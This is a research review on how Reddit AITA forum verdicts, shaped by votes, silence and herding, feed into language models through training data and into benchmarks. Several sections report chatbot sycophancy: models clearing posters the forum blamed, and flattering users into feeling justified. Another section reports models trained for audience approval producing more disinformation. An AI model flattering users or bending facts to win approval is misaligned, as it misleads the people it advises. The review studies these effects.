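Delphi provides evidence that a model can take on the outlook of its judges. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave it three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views, which they adapted because Delphi could only classify a statement as good, bad or neutral. In part of one questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every original statement and rejected almost every direct negation, so those answers couldn't be used to rank its moral concerns. The researchers therefore measured how consistently it also rejected milder opposing versions, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history."

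Delphi's answers gave the most weight to personal autonomy, followed by religious purity and then community. Of five moral concerns, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty lowest. The answers agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harming someone for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the moral principles of the groups its annotators came from, since earlier research had found a similar emphasis on autonomy among Americans, especially younger ones.

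The comparison is indirect because the annotators never filled in the questionnaires. Delphi's base model was also trained on a great deal of English text before any moral labels, and some of Delphi's outlook may come from that text. Giving the base model the same questionnaires would have helped separate the two influences. At most, the study shows that a model can learn its annotators' sincere views. It wasn't designed to test what happens when annotators say something they don't believe.

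### Three models with different verdicts

A small art project from 2022 shows more directly what happens when one side's verdicts are missing. Tech Brew's *Fan of r/AmItheAsshole?* reports that the artist Morry Kolman and the developer Alex Petros trained three versions of GPT-3 on AITA material. One was trained on all the posts in their dataset, another only on posts where the poster was found at fault, and the third only on posts where the poster was cleared. Visitors to their website could describe a situation and read an answer from each version.

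The blaming model generated a condemnation of a user who had brought chicken noodle soup to a sick friend. When the prompt described someone saving a child from drowning, the model often generated text accusing the rescuer of wanting praise. The absolving model generated a reply that it was fine for Elon Musk to buy Twitter.

For a model that has seen only YTA, *q* is 1, so the output that minimizes the loss is YTA for every story, including the one about the soup. The model then gives the kind of reasons that came with YTA in its training data. Kolman and Petros deliberately removed one side to show people that such models imitate whatever they are given. The model would have turned out the same if fear of downvotes had kept everyone on that side from commenting. However, the project includes no measurements, and no real thread is as one-sided as its datasets.

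### Upvotes as a reward

So far the models have learned to predict a verdict. Developers can also use votes to teach a model what to write. They usually start with a preference model, which reads a text and gives it a score. During its training it sees two texts, A and B, of which people preferred A, and the loss is

−log σ(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)

where *s* is the score and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns the difference into a probability. If people prefer A 60% of the time, the best-fitting difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then train a chatbot to write texts that score highly.

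For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made 1.1 million pairs of comment sequences from Reddit. The two sequences in each pair were identical except for the last comment, and the researchers marked the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They also made 5.8 million pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits. They trained preference models on these pairs first, then on smaller, more carefully made datasets, including ETHICS.

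They chose Reddit communities that they thought had good data, including ones for relationship advice and for changing people's views. They left out AITA because they wanted to use ETHICS later, and it already contains AITA posts. They didn't give the quality of AITA's votes as a reason, so the omission doesn't show that they thought the forum's data was poor.

This practice helped larger models do well on the later tasks with fewer examples. But models did better if they first learned only to sort texts into good and bad, rather than to rank them by exact popularity. On average they were 5% more accurate after 500 pairs of later training, and 2% more accurate after 5,000. Askell and colleagues think that models often have to unlearn a detailed ranking when the next task ranks things differently. They also found that learning from preferences transferred poorly unless the model also kept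 learning to write the better text. They suspect that it otherwise picks up trivial features, such as length. Both findings suggest that votes teach a model some things about good writing, along with some that are specific to winning votes.

An early comment has more time to collect votes, so anyone who simply compares totals mistakes this head start for quality. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, counted one comment as preferred over another only if it was posted later and got at least twice as many upvotes. This gave them 1.37 million pairs from 187 Reddit communities. The rule removes the advantage of being early, but it can't remove herding that starts once a late comment has pulled ahead, and it has no effect on what people dared to write.

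Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model does better when told which community it is writing for. Their preference model picked the winning comment 63.3% to 66.1% of the time without the community's name, depending on the topic, and 64.2% to 66.2% with it. The largest gain was 1.2 percentage points, for communities about gender and sexuality. They also trained models to write answers. Human judges preferred the answers from models given the right name, and those answers also scored better on automatic measures. A wrong name made the answers worse. A model can therefore learn to adapt its answers to an audience, though its predictions of votes remain far from reliable. These results don't show whether the votes match what community members privately think.

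Using votes as a reward can also exaggerate a preference that the votes measured correctly. Developers normally limit how far a chatbot may drift from its original behaviour, with a setting called β. At the best solution, a difference in score multiplies the original odds of writing A instead of B by

exp((*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) / β)

Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to write NTA or YTA about a certain kind of post, and 60% of readers prefer the NTA answer. With β at 1, it learns to write NTA 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and it writes NTA 98% of the time. A model that predicts verdicts would reproduce the 60–40 split. So even honest votes can make a chatbot sound far more certain than the voters were, and if the votes were distorted, it could exaggerate a split that was already wrong.

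### Training for an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied how a model's writing changes when it learns from an audience's choices. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, sell products, campaign for political candidates and post about news. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story, and another language model, playing 20 people, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, with the loss −log *p* for the whole text. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on the messages.

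A third model checked the results for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before training and after the second version.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist campaign message | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in post | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
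| Disinformation in post | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the source was at least 78. The largest change was in Qwen's news posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about one post in 60 to one in 21. But Llama's news posts became both more accurate and more popular, so pleasing this audience didn't require making things up.

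The study doesn't show how much of the change came from the audience, because El and Zou compared each trained model only with the same model before training. If fine-tuning on any self-written messages makes a model less careful, the rates would rise regardless of what the audience liked. This may have happened in the sales task, where, after the first version of the training, Qwen's messages won only 0.08 percentage points more often than before, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Training another copy on the losing messages would settle the question with fairly little extra work.

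The audience was also artificial. El and Zou checked its choices against those of real people for one model on one task. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons, but the study didn't test whether they would also prefer the misleading ones.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, included the kind of control group that El and Zou lacked. They trained models on real tweets that were either popular or ignored, with the same amount of text in each group. Their main definition of "junk" combined popularity with shortness, but they also tested the two separately on one model, Llama 3 8B. In that test, popular tweets had more than 500 likes, shares and replies, and ignored tweets had none.

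Selecting tweets by popularity alone changed the model's results on two tests. It answered 54.1% of a set of difficult science questions correctly after training on the popular tweets, compared with 70.7% after training on the ignored ones. On a test of harmful requests, where a higher risk score means that the model complied more readily, it scored 71.2 after training on the popular tweets and 64.8 after training on the ignored ones.

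However, popularity wasn't assigned at random. Tweets with 500 likes differ from tweets with none in topic, tone and author, and any of these could have caused the damage. Adding false upvotes to randomly chosen comments, as Muchnik and colleagues did, is one way to separate the effect of votes from that of content. The models of Xing and colleagues also didn't learn or give verdicts on anyone's conduct. They did worse at science questions, which is a different problem from being too sure that a poster is in the right.

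### Copying norms from a dataset

Other recent work trains models on moral rules written about forum stories. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B to write rules of thumb and predict ethical judgments. The models matched the dataset's answers more closely if they first learned to name the moral concern involved, such as fairness or loyalty. This method would therefore help a model learn distorted labels too.

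In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) took 2,894 examples about fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101 and had GPT-5 mini write an opposite, norm-breaking version of each. They trained one copy of each of three models on the original norms and another copy on the reversed ones, then tested all six on 100 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI assistant discovers a secret that the user is keeping from a partner and has to choose whether to reveal or conceal it.

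Training on the reversed norms changed how the models justified their choices. Without special instructions, the original LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40% of the answers researchers checked by hand and moral principles in another 40%. After training on the reversed norms, it cited self-interest in 85%. The shift was about 65% for Pixtral, which also produced many incoherent answers, and much weaker for Qwen. A single instruction to value honesty and fairness could undo the effect, making all three versions of LLaMA give only moral reasons. With the opposite instruction, the original version gave selfish reasons 85% of the time.

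The phrase "protect reputation" appeared in nearly 10% of the norm-breaking LLaMA's answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that the frequency of such words in the training data closely predicted their frequency in the answers, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.90. The model was using vocabulary that another AI had written into its training data, so the phrase doesn't show that the model had learned to care about its reputation.

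Paid workers wrote the rules in Social Chemistry 101 and saw only the titles of the AITA posts, although the paper describes the dataset as containing the confrontational norms of AITA's users. The experiment is good evidence that a few thousand examples can change a model's moral reasoning. It can't show that commenters' wish for approval affects the model, because the data included none of their verdicts.

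### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of reputation on moral labels. Xing and colleagues come closest by comparing popular with unpopular text, but they compared whole tweets, not moral labels. The ETHICS classifiers, Delphi, the art project and the reversed norms all show that models follow their training data, as expected from the loss function.

A direct test would train one model on private verdicts and another on public verdicts about the same posts. Researchers could extend the randomised comparison of public and private judges to 2,000 new AITA posts and collect ten verdicts of each kind on every post, so that neither model learns from noisier labels. They would need to invite more people to the public group, since some would stay silent. With 20,000 verdicts of each kind, the standard error of the average difference would be about half a percentage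 point, or somewhat more because verdicts within a public thread influence each other. Even a 2-point difference should be detectable in the labels.

The researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on each set, using the whole distribution of verdicts as the target. They would also train a third copy on a second batch of private verdicts, to see how much two models differ when their labels differ only by chance. All three would then predict new private and public verdicts on posts none of them had seen.

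The comparison should use the models' probabilities, because accuracy would hide the difference between them. If 60% of people favour NTA in private and 68% in public, both models should answer NTA and get the same accuracy score. If the public model's probabilities were 8 points further towards the majority, it would have reproduced the whole distortion. A smaller gap would suggest that some of the distortion depends on chance events in the thread, or that the model's earlier training limited how much of it the model learned. A larger gap is unlikely with this target, but it could well appear in a version trained only on winning verdicts.

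An easier first step could use existing data. The study by Chen and colleagues collected about 32 private first verdicts on each of 135 AITA posts. Researchers could train a model on comment counts from other threads and check whether its probabilities for these posts are closer to the forum's split or to the private split. Since the private judges were older than typical commenters and many lived in other countries, a better match with the forum wouldn't prove that the audience was responsible. A better match with the private verdicts would be more informative, because it would suggest that the model had not learned the forum's extra agreement.

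## Forum verdicts as a standard for judging current chatbots

Distorted AITA verdicts can mislead researchers even if nobody trains a model on them. Many studies now treat the forum's verdicts as the correct answers. Researchers show a chatbot a post, ask who was in the wrong, and count how often it agrees with the forum. If the verdicts are biased in one direction, an unbiased chatbot will seem biased in the other.

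Suppose a chatbot blames the poster in 30% of a set of posts. The forum blames the poster in 45% of them, and a panel of people who judge in private does so in 35%. By the forum's standard, the chatbot is too lenient by 15 percentage points. By the panel's standard, it is too lenient by 5. The other 10 points are the difference between the forum and the panel:

measured leniency = (panel − chatbot) + (forum − panel)

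The error can also run the opposite way. If commenters like to comfort posters, the forum might blame only 25% of them:

| Forum blames | Panel blames | Chatbot blames | Leniency by forum | Leniency by panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35% | 30% | 15 points | 5 points |
| 25% | 35% | 30% | −5 points | 5 points |

In the second row the chatbot looks too harsh, although it is exactly as lenient as before. We don't know which row is closer to reality. The rough comparison with private judges suggested that commenters agree with each other too much, but not that they are too harsh or too kind.

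Researchers need reliable forum verdicts to show that chatbots are more lenient than people. They don't need them to show that one chatbot is more lenient than another, because the forum's error cancels out when they compare the two chatbots' blame rates on the same posts.

### Comparing verdicts

Early results didn't show chatbots leaning in the same direction. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 AITA posts and asked for one of the five verdict codes and a short explanation for each. They used the top comment as the forum's verdict.

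| Judge | NTA | YTA |
|---|---|---|
| Forum (top comment) | 76.4% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 79.2% |

Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 were more lenient than the forum, GPT-3.5 was stricter, and Llama 2 blamed nearly every poster. Gemma and Mistral were stricter than the table suggests because they often chose ESH, which also faults the poster. Counting ESH, they blamed the poster in 39% and 42% of posts, respectively, compared with about 19% for the forum. The last three models in the table are small, and their odd distributions may come more from trouble with the task than from any moral outlook.

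GPT-4 cleared posters about as often as the forum did, but not always the same ones. Its agreement with the forum was 0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Given how lopsided the verdicts were, this means the two agreed on roughly 73% of posts, compared with about 60% by chance.

One post shows how much can depend on a single comment. The poster refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for a sister with social anxiety, and told her to do it herself. The top comment said YTA and called the refusal "a cruel power play". Only two of the seven models gave the same verdict. The other five answered NTA, NAH or ESH, which are all wrong according to the answer key. The comment makes a good point about the stakes for the sister, but readers may have upvoted its anger as well as its verdict.

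Newer models look more consistently lenient. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, compared five models' verdicts with the forum's flair on 847 highly rated posts, leaving out contested cases. The models' majority vote cleared 36.0% of the posters the forum had blamed, but blamed only 9.9% of those the forum had cleared. Individual models varied, with OpenAI's o4-mini clearing almost half of the blamed posters and Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreeing with the forum about equally often in both directions.

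Random errors in the forum's labels could produce some of this asymmetry, because YTA posts are the minority on AITA. Suppose a private panel would blame the poster in 200 of 1,000 posts, and the forum mislabels a random 5% of both the posts the panel would blame and those it would clear. The forum then labels 230 posts YTA, including 40 (17%) that the panel would clear, and 770 posts NTA, including 10 (1.3%) that the panel would blame. Judged by those labels, a chatbot that agreed with the panel every time would appear to excuse 17% of wrongdoers and condemn 1.3% of innocent posters.

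Errors at that rate would explain about half of the 36%, but the actual share is probably smaller because Li and colleagues removed contested posts. Real leniency is still the more likely explanation for much of the gap.

### Comparing whole distributions

When researchers reduce a thread to one verdict, they lose the disagreement among its commenters. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) preserved that disagreement by using 51,776 individual comment verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas. For each dilemma, they asked each model for as many answers as there were human verdicts, then compared the share of human verdicts that found the poster's behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that did.

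The shares differed by an average of 25 percentage points for the best single models, all from OpenAI, and by 22 for a mixed panel of models. The gap was small when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but it grew to about 34 points for the OpenAI models in the most divided threads. There, these models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a judge who always sides with the majority will be 5 points away from a thread split 95–5 but 45 points away from one split 55–45. A large gap can therefore mean that a chatbot is consistent, not that its moral views are unusual. Russo and colleagues reasonably reply that people most need advice on divided cases and benefit from hearing more than one view.

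Exaggerated agreement among commenters distorts results more here than in a test that scores only the majority verdict. In the earlier invented example, readers privately split 60–40, but the comments split 86–14 because some readers stayed silent. A chatbot that answered NTA 60% of the time would exactly match the readers' private views but differ from the forum's comments by 26 percentage points.

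Russo and colleagues also brought models closer to the forum by prompting them with sets of values that commenters often mention for the topic at hand, which improved alignment by 64.3%. Aligning the chatbot in the example more closely with the forum would move it further from its readers.

### The question changes the answer

A chatbot's leniency also depends on how researchers ask for its verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models on 2,939 posts from early 2025. Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the same question was asked twice. Retelling the story without the forum's language, in the first or third person, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

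Removing the instructions had an even larger effect. On a sample chosen to include a balanced mix of verdicts, the models put the blame on the poster alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict. When they received only the story, this fell to 9.2%. Many of these replies gave support and practical advice, and 21% contained no verdict at all. (A second model had to infer the verdicts from the text, which adds some error.)

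If a researcher compares commenters' verdict codes with a chatbot's open-ended advice, the chatbot will seem more lenient partly because it is advising rather than judging. A user who wants advice may still be worse off if the chatbot never mentions that they behaved badly.

When the researchers added lines such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models blamed the narrator 1.9 percentage points more often, so they weren't simply agreeing with the narrator.

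The words offered as answers can affect a verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models about 20 standard moral dilemmas, varying whether the question used "approve" or "oppose" and which answer came first. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, tended strongly to answer "no" to both questions. Most of this came from the word "no" itself, and the rest from the order of the options. The effect may differ in size for YTA and NTA, but researchers who force a choice between them should check for it. As an alternative, Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had another model classify it. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored.

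### Tests for flattery

Leniency matters most in research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced a widely used test, ELEPHANT, in *Social Sycophancy*. They took 2,000 AITA posts with a YTA top comment and 2,000 with an NTA top comment. On average, eight models judged the poster not at fault in 42% of the YTA cases, ranging from 18% to 65%.

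A related study by much of the same team, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. The 11 models it tested on 2,000 YTA posts affirmed the poster 51% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 0%.

That baseline is zero because the researchers selected posts on which the top comment said YTA, so other people on the forum may still have cleared these posters. A fairer baseline would be how often a second group of people clears the same posters. If a private panel cleared 20 in 100 and a chatbot cleared 51, the chatbot would have cleared between 31 and 51 posters whom the panel blamed, depending on how many posters both cleared.

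A model that guessed at random would also clear about half of the posters. Because the test included only YTA posts, the 51% figure could reflect either flattery or guessing. Li and colleagues found that their models rarely blamed a poster whom the forum had cleared, which makes guessing less plausible.

The *Science* study acknowledges that the forum's verdicts may reflect the norms and biases of a particular population, but reports that the finding holds when judgments from online crowdworkers replace the forum's. This is the most useful check for the influence of reputation, because crowdworkers have no karma to gain and no thread to agree with. The forum's incentives are therefore unlikely to have created the whole effect.

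A later version of ELEPHANT relies less on the forum being right. It presents the same conflict twice, once from each side, and counts the model as sycophantic if it answers NTA both times, because it then seems to be siding with whoever is speaking. In one pair, the first account is from a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the second is from the mother.

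But the models can answer only YTA or NTA. A model that would answer that neither the teenager nor the mother did anything wrong has to choose NTA twice. The test therefore still depends on the forum for the assumption that somebody was at fault. Allowing NAH would largely fix this.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the two-sided test on 1,000 pairs with more recent models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They compared the consumer websites with the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through its API, but in only 43.0% on its website. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on its website than through its API. Errors in the forum's verdicts can't explain these differences, because the posts were the same. A study that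 tests only the API may give a poor estimate of what the public sees.

Klem and Peters warn against treating AITA verdicts as objective moral truth, though their other measures also use posts the forum judged YTA. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) likewise uses ELEPHANT's 2,000 YTA posts to track sycophancy across successive stages of training. Other papers don't use the forum's verdicts as correct answers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses 200 AITA posts but treats them as having no single correct judgment. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), validated with 877 people, readers rate the chatbot's behaviour in a conversation. Ratings avoid the forum's errors, but a reader can mistake deserved reassurance for flattery, and the scale's scores also rose with perceived empathy.

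### Why forum labels can still be useful

An answer key with two options only has to identify the majority verdict. Silence and herding usually exaggerate a majority without reversing it, so the forum's verdict should be fairly reliable when almost everybody agrees. One poster in ELEPHANT had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. GPT-4o cleared the poster and praised the intention to clean up. A private panel would be very unlikely to do the same.

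This defence works better for some datasets than others. Li and colleagues removed contested posts, and Russo and colleagues report results separately for each level of agreement. ELEPHANT takes its labels from the top comment, which doesn't guarantee that commenters agreed, so its 2,000 YTA posts could include contested ones.

The *Science* study also has evidence that doesn't use AITA verdicts. The 11 models it tested endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Two research assistants checked a sample of the statements and rated 85% and 97% of them as harmful to affirm. In a third dataset, of general advice questions, the models endorsed users' actions 48% more often than people did. This dataset is less independent of forum votes because some of the human answers were top-voted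 Reddit replies.

The best evidence that flattery does harm comes from an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a flattering version, which treated their actions as justified, or to one that treated their actions as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version ended up about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They still rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

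This experiment uses no forum labels, so bias in AITA verdicts can't undermine it. But it had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may have come from the critical version making people doubt themselves rather than the flattering one making them more confident. Greater confidence is also harmful only for users who were in the wrong, and nobody checked who was. Still, the flattering version took the user's side regardless of the facts, and at least some of those users were probably in the wrong.

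In two further experiments, a total of 1,605 participants were asked to imagine themselves in one of four AITA conflicts, and the effects were larger. But the forum had judged these posts YTA, so the claim that participants *should* have felt less justified does depend on the forum's verdicts.

### Have the models already read the answers?

Language models train on large amounts of public Reddit text, which may include the AITA posts used to test them, along with the replies. A model that has memorized those verdicts will match the forum's judgment more often than it would on new posts, and any distortion it repeats will look like accurate moral judgment.

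Memorisation is less of a worry for the main finding about leniency than for claims that a model judges as people do. A model that had memorised the YTA verdicts would blame those posters, so memorisation should make the models look *less* sycophantic. This matters for ELEPHANT, which took its posts from older AITA collections.

The simplest protection is to use posts written after the model's training data ends. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts from October 2022 to March 2023 for this reason, although some developers had not published a cut-off date. Their later study used posts from January to March 2025. Li and colleagues used posts from 2018 to 2025, which other websites may have copied because they are among the forum's highest rated.

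Any set of recent posts goes out of date once developers train new models on it, and newer posts are more likely to be written by AI. Testing a model on posts newer than its training data also rules out only memory of those particular threads. A model trained on years of earlier threads may still have learned how AITA usually responds to a story about a mother-in-law.

Russo and colleagues took 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one without the forum's typical language. They then used the same model to classify three times whether each rewritten post seemed to come from AITA, and kept only the 7.2% that it never classified as AITA posts.

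This makes it harder for a model to use its knowledge of the forum, but the filter probably removed many posts the model had never seen, because a model can recognise a style of story without remembering the verdict. The remaining stories may be unusual for AITA. In addition, the commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged the rewritten ones. Retelling a story changed about a quarter of verdicts in the later study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, so some of the gap between models and people could come from the rewriting.

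Researchers could measure memorisation more directly by comparing a model's agreement with the forum on posts from just before and just after its training cut-off date. A sudden drop after the cut-off would suggest that the model had memorised verdicts. Researchers would need to keep the posts' original wording and match the two sets for topic and for how much forum users agreed with each other.

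### What Reddit's answer engine passes on

Forum votes can also affect an AI's answers without any training on verdicts. Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool, picks comments from relevant threads and combines them into one reply. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, tested which comments it picks. They took 10,000 questions based on posts from 20 communities and submitted each one three times. AITA wasn't one of the communities, but several covered similar problems, including relationships, marriage and parenting.

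The tool strongly favoured comments that were already popular. The typical comment it used had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the typical comment it didn't use. The comments it used were also posted earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the original post instead of 5.9. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments, but only 0.53% of those it used.

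Popular comments may answer the question better, in which case the tool should select them. The researchers couldn't measure relevance directly, but the preference for visible comments remained when they looked only at direct replies to the post and when they tested how sensitive the result was to unmeasured factors. A commenter's karma had no clear overall association with selection, so the tool seems to select comments more for their popularity than for their writer's reputation.

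In the invented thread described earlier, eleven YTA comments had 40 votes between them, while one NTA comment had 900. A tool with these preferences would probably quote the NTA comment and could easily leave out the view of most commenters. The result resembles a label taken from the top comment, except that the user gets a paragraph of advice with no count of the verdicts.

The tool doesn't copy every preference of the voters. Voters slightly favoured toxic comments, but among comments with similar visibility, the tool was less likely to pick the toxic ones. It was also more likely to pick formal writing than personal stories, and it then removed most of the remaining signs of personal experience. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments it quoted, but only 0.06% of its answers. A comment like "My sister did this to me and I never forgave her" can become general advice about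 siblings, which makes it harder for readers to notice that the advice came from one person's experience.

General-purpose chatbots seem to use Reddit much less when they search. When Goyal and colleagues required GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 to search the web for 1,000 of the same questions, only 7 of the models' 4,170 citations were to Reddit. If forum votes influence the advice these models give, they probably do so mainly through training data.

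## Correcting labels that have already been collected

Researchers can revise a thread's official verdict by counting the comments differently, giving some of them more weight, or trying to estimate opinions that nobody posted. Most of these methods use only the thread, which has no record of the people who read it without commenting.

### Counting comments instead of votes

The simplest correction is to ignore votes and count each top-level comment once, as Scruples does. In the earlier invented example, a 60–40 split of private opinion became 240 votes to 10. Counting comments gives 60 to 10, which lowers the recorded agreement from 96% to 86%. Herding among voters no longer affects the total, and neither do votes a comment got because of its humor or position on the page.

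Some evidence suggests that Reddit scores are a poor guide to what people independently prefer. Glenski and colleagues built an online game, GuessTheKarma, to collect people's choices between images without the influence of scores or rankings. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) reports that Reddit scores did not predict those choices very well across 400 pairs. The game tested images rather than moral verdicts, but researchers could build a similar one with AITA comments.

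A comment count still can't correct for silence or insincere verdicts, and it discards the opinions of readers who vote but never comment.

### Using early comments

Late commenters may have read the popular verdicts before writing their own, so a researcher could keep only the early comments. The cut-off would have to come within minutes of the post, because the eventual top comment tends to appear by then. That leaves too few comments to label a single post reliably.

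People who want a higher public rank have a reason to comment early, so a sample of early comments could contain less herding but more posturing. Early commenters can also often guess from the story which side will be popular.

Hiding the scores is a milder version of the same repair. *Contest Mode*, a discussion on the support forum for the Discourse software, quotes a description of a Reddit setting of the same name that shows comments in random order, hides their scores and collapses replies. Comments written under this setting should be less affected by votes. But readers can still see the verdict codes in other top-level comments, and random order doesn't hide how many of them say NTA. A dataset maker would also need to know when moderators had the setting switched on.

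An easier cut-off is when the bot publishes the official verdict. Goglia and colleagues studied 4,695 threads that remained active after the 18-hour mark. In a sample of 800, they compared the last 50 comments before the verdict with the 50 before those and detected no difference in the mix of judgments. The first 50 comments after the verdict differed, and fewer of them contained a judgment.

Goglia and colleagues conclude that users don't conform to the official verdict, since disagreement within threads stayed about the same after it was published. However, they measured disagreement over all the comments posted so far, including those from before the verdict. The threads averaged around 850 comments, so a few dozen late ones could all agree with the verdict and barely change the result. Users also posted fewer judgments after the verdict, which could mean that some dissenters stopped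 bothering, or just that people saw no point in voting after the count had closed.

Dropping comments posted after the verdict is sensible and loses little. But readers could already see which comments were winning during the first 18 hours, and dropping later comments can't undo whatever influence that had.

### Adjusting votes for visibility and earlier votes

Researchers who want to keep the votes can try to estimate how people would have voted under fairer conditions. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, do this for answers on StackExchange. They model the chance that a vote is positive as

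σ(*q* + λ*R* + ν*L* + β / (1 + *D*))

where σ turns any number into a probability, *R* is the share of earlier votes that were positive, *L* is the answer's relative length and *D* is its position on the page, with 1 at the top. The values of λ and β measure how strongly a community follows earlier votes and favours high positions. What remains is *q*, the answer's estimated quality. The method then averages the predicted vote over many possible positions and vote histories, so that no answer benefits from the ones it happened to have.

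In a small demonstration, two answers each received three upvotes, but one was always at the top and the other second. The lower answer received a slightly higher quality estimate (0.486 against 0.466) because upvotes are harder to get in second position. Votes that go against the majority so far also count for more than votes that follow it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 120 StackExchange communities. Nobody knows the true quality of the answers, so they used two substitutes: the tone of the comments below each answer and helpfulness ratings by GPT-4o. The adjusted rankings matched these substitutes better than raw votes did in 79% to 84% of communities, depending on the measure. The match was still weak. In the politics community, the average rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

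The method would be hard to use on AITA because it needs the order in which votes arrived, and Reddit gives researchers only the total. It also estimates whether a vote would be positive, not how many people would have voted if the comment had been elsewhere on the page. To correct a vote-weighted label, researchers would need to know how many readers saw each comment. On AITA, *q* would also combine agreement with the verdict and enjoyment of the writing.

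Researchers can also easily misjudge how much to correct. A good answer attracts votes both early and late, so an ordinary regression can attribute the effect of quality to herding. Dev and colleagues tried to avoid this error with *instruments*. An instrument for early votes, for example, is a factor that changes those votes and affects the answer's final total only through them. Researchers can use data to show that an instrument is related to early votes, but they have to argue that it affects the total in no other way. On StackExchange sites, this approach suggested that ordinary regression had overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It also suggested that ordinary regression had understated the influence of an answer's position by a factor of up to 1.9, and that of its author's gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2.

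AITA displays commenters' ranks publicly, so the result for badges matters there. If readers favour high-ranking commenters, vote totals partly reflect past popularity. Dev and colleagues found that badge type affected votes more than the author's numerical reputation score did, so a visible title may well have its own effect.

### Giving under-represented groups more weight

Other corrections adjust for who takes part. In Hou and colleagues' sample, women wrote 81% of the comments. A researcher could estimate the verdicts of a group split evenly between men and women by weighting each man's verdict by 50/19 (about 2.6) and each woman's by 50/81 (about 0.6).

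Reweighting comments by gender alone would change little. Commenters favour posters of their own gender only slightly, so moving from 81% women to 50% among commenters would change the share who clear a female poster by about 1 percentage point. Unequal weights also make small samples noisier. A thread with eight comments, the median in Scruples, would be about as informative as one with five equally weighted comments.

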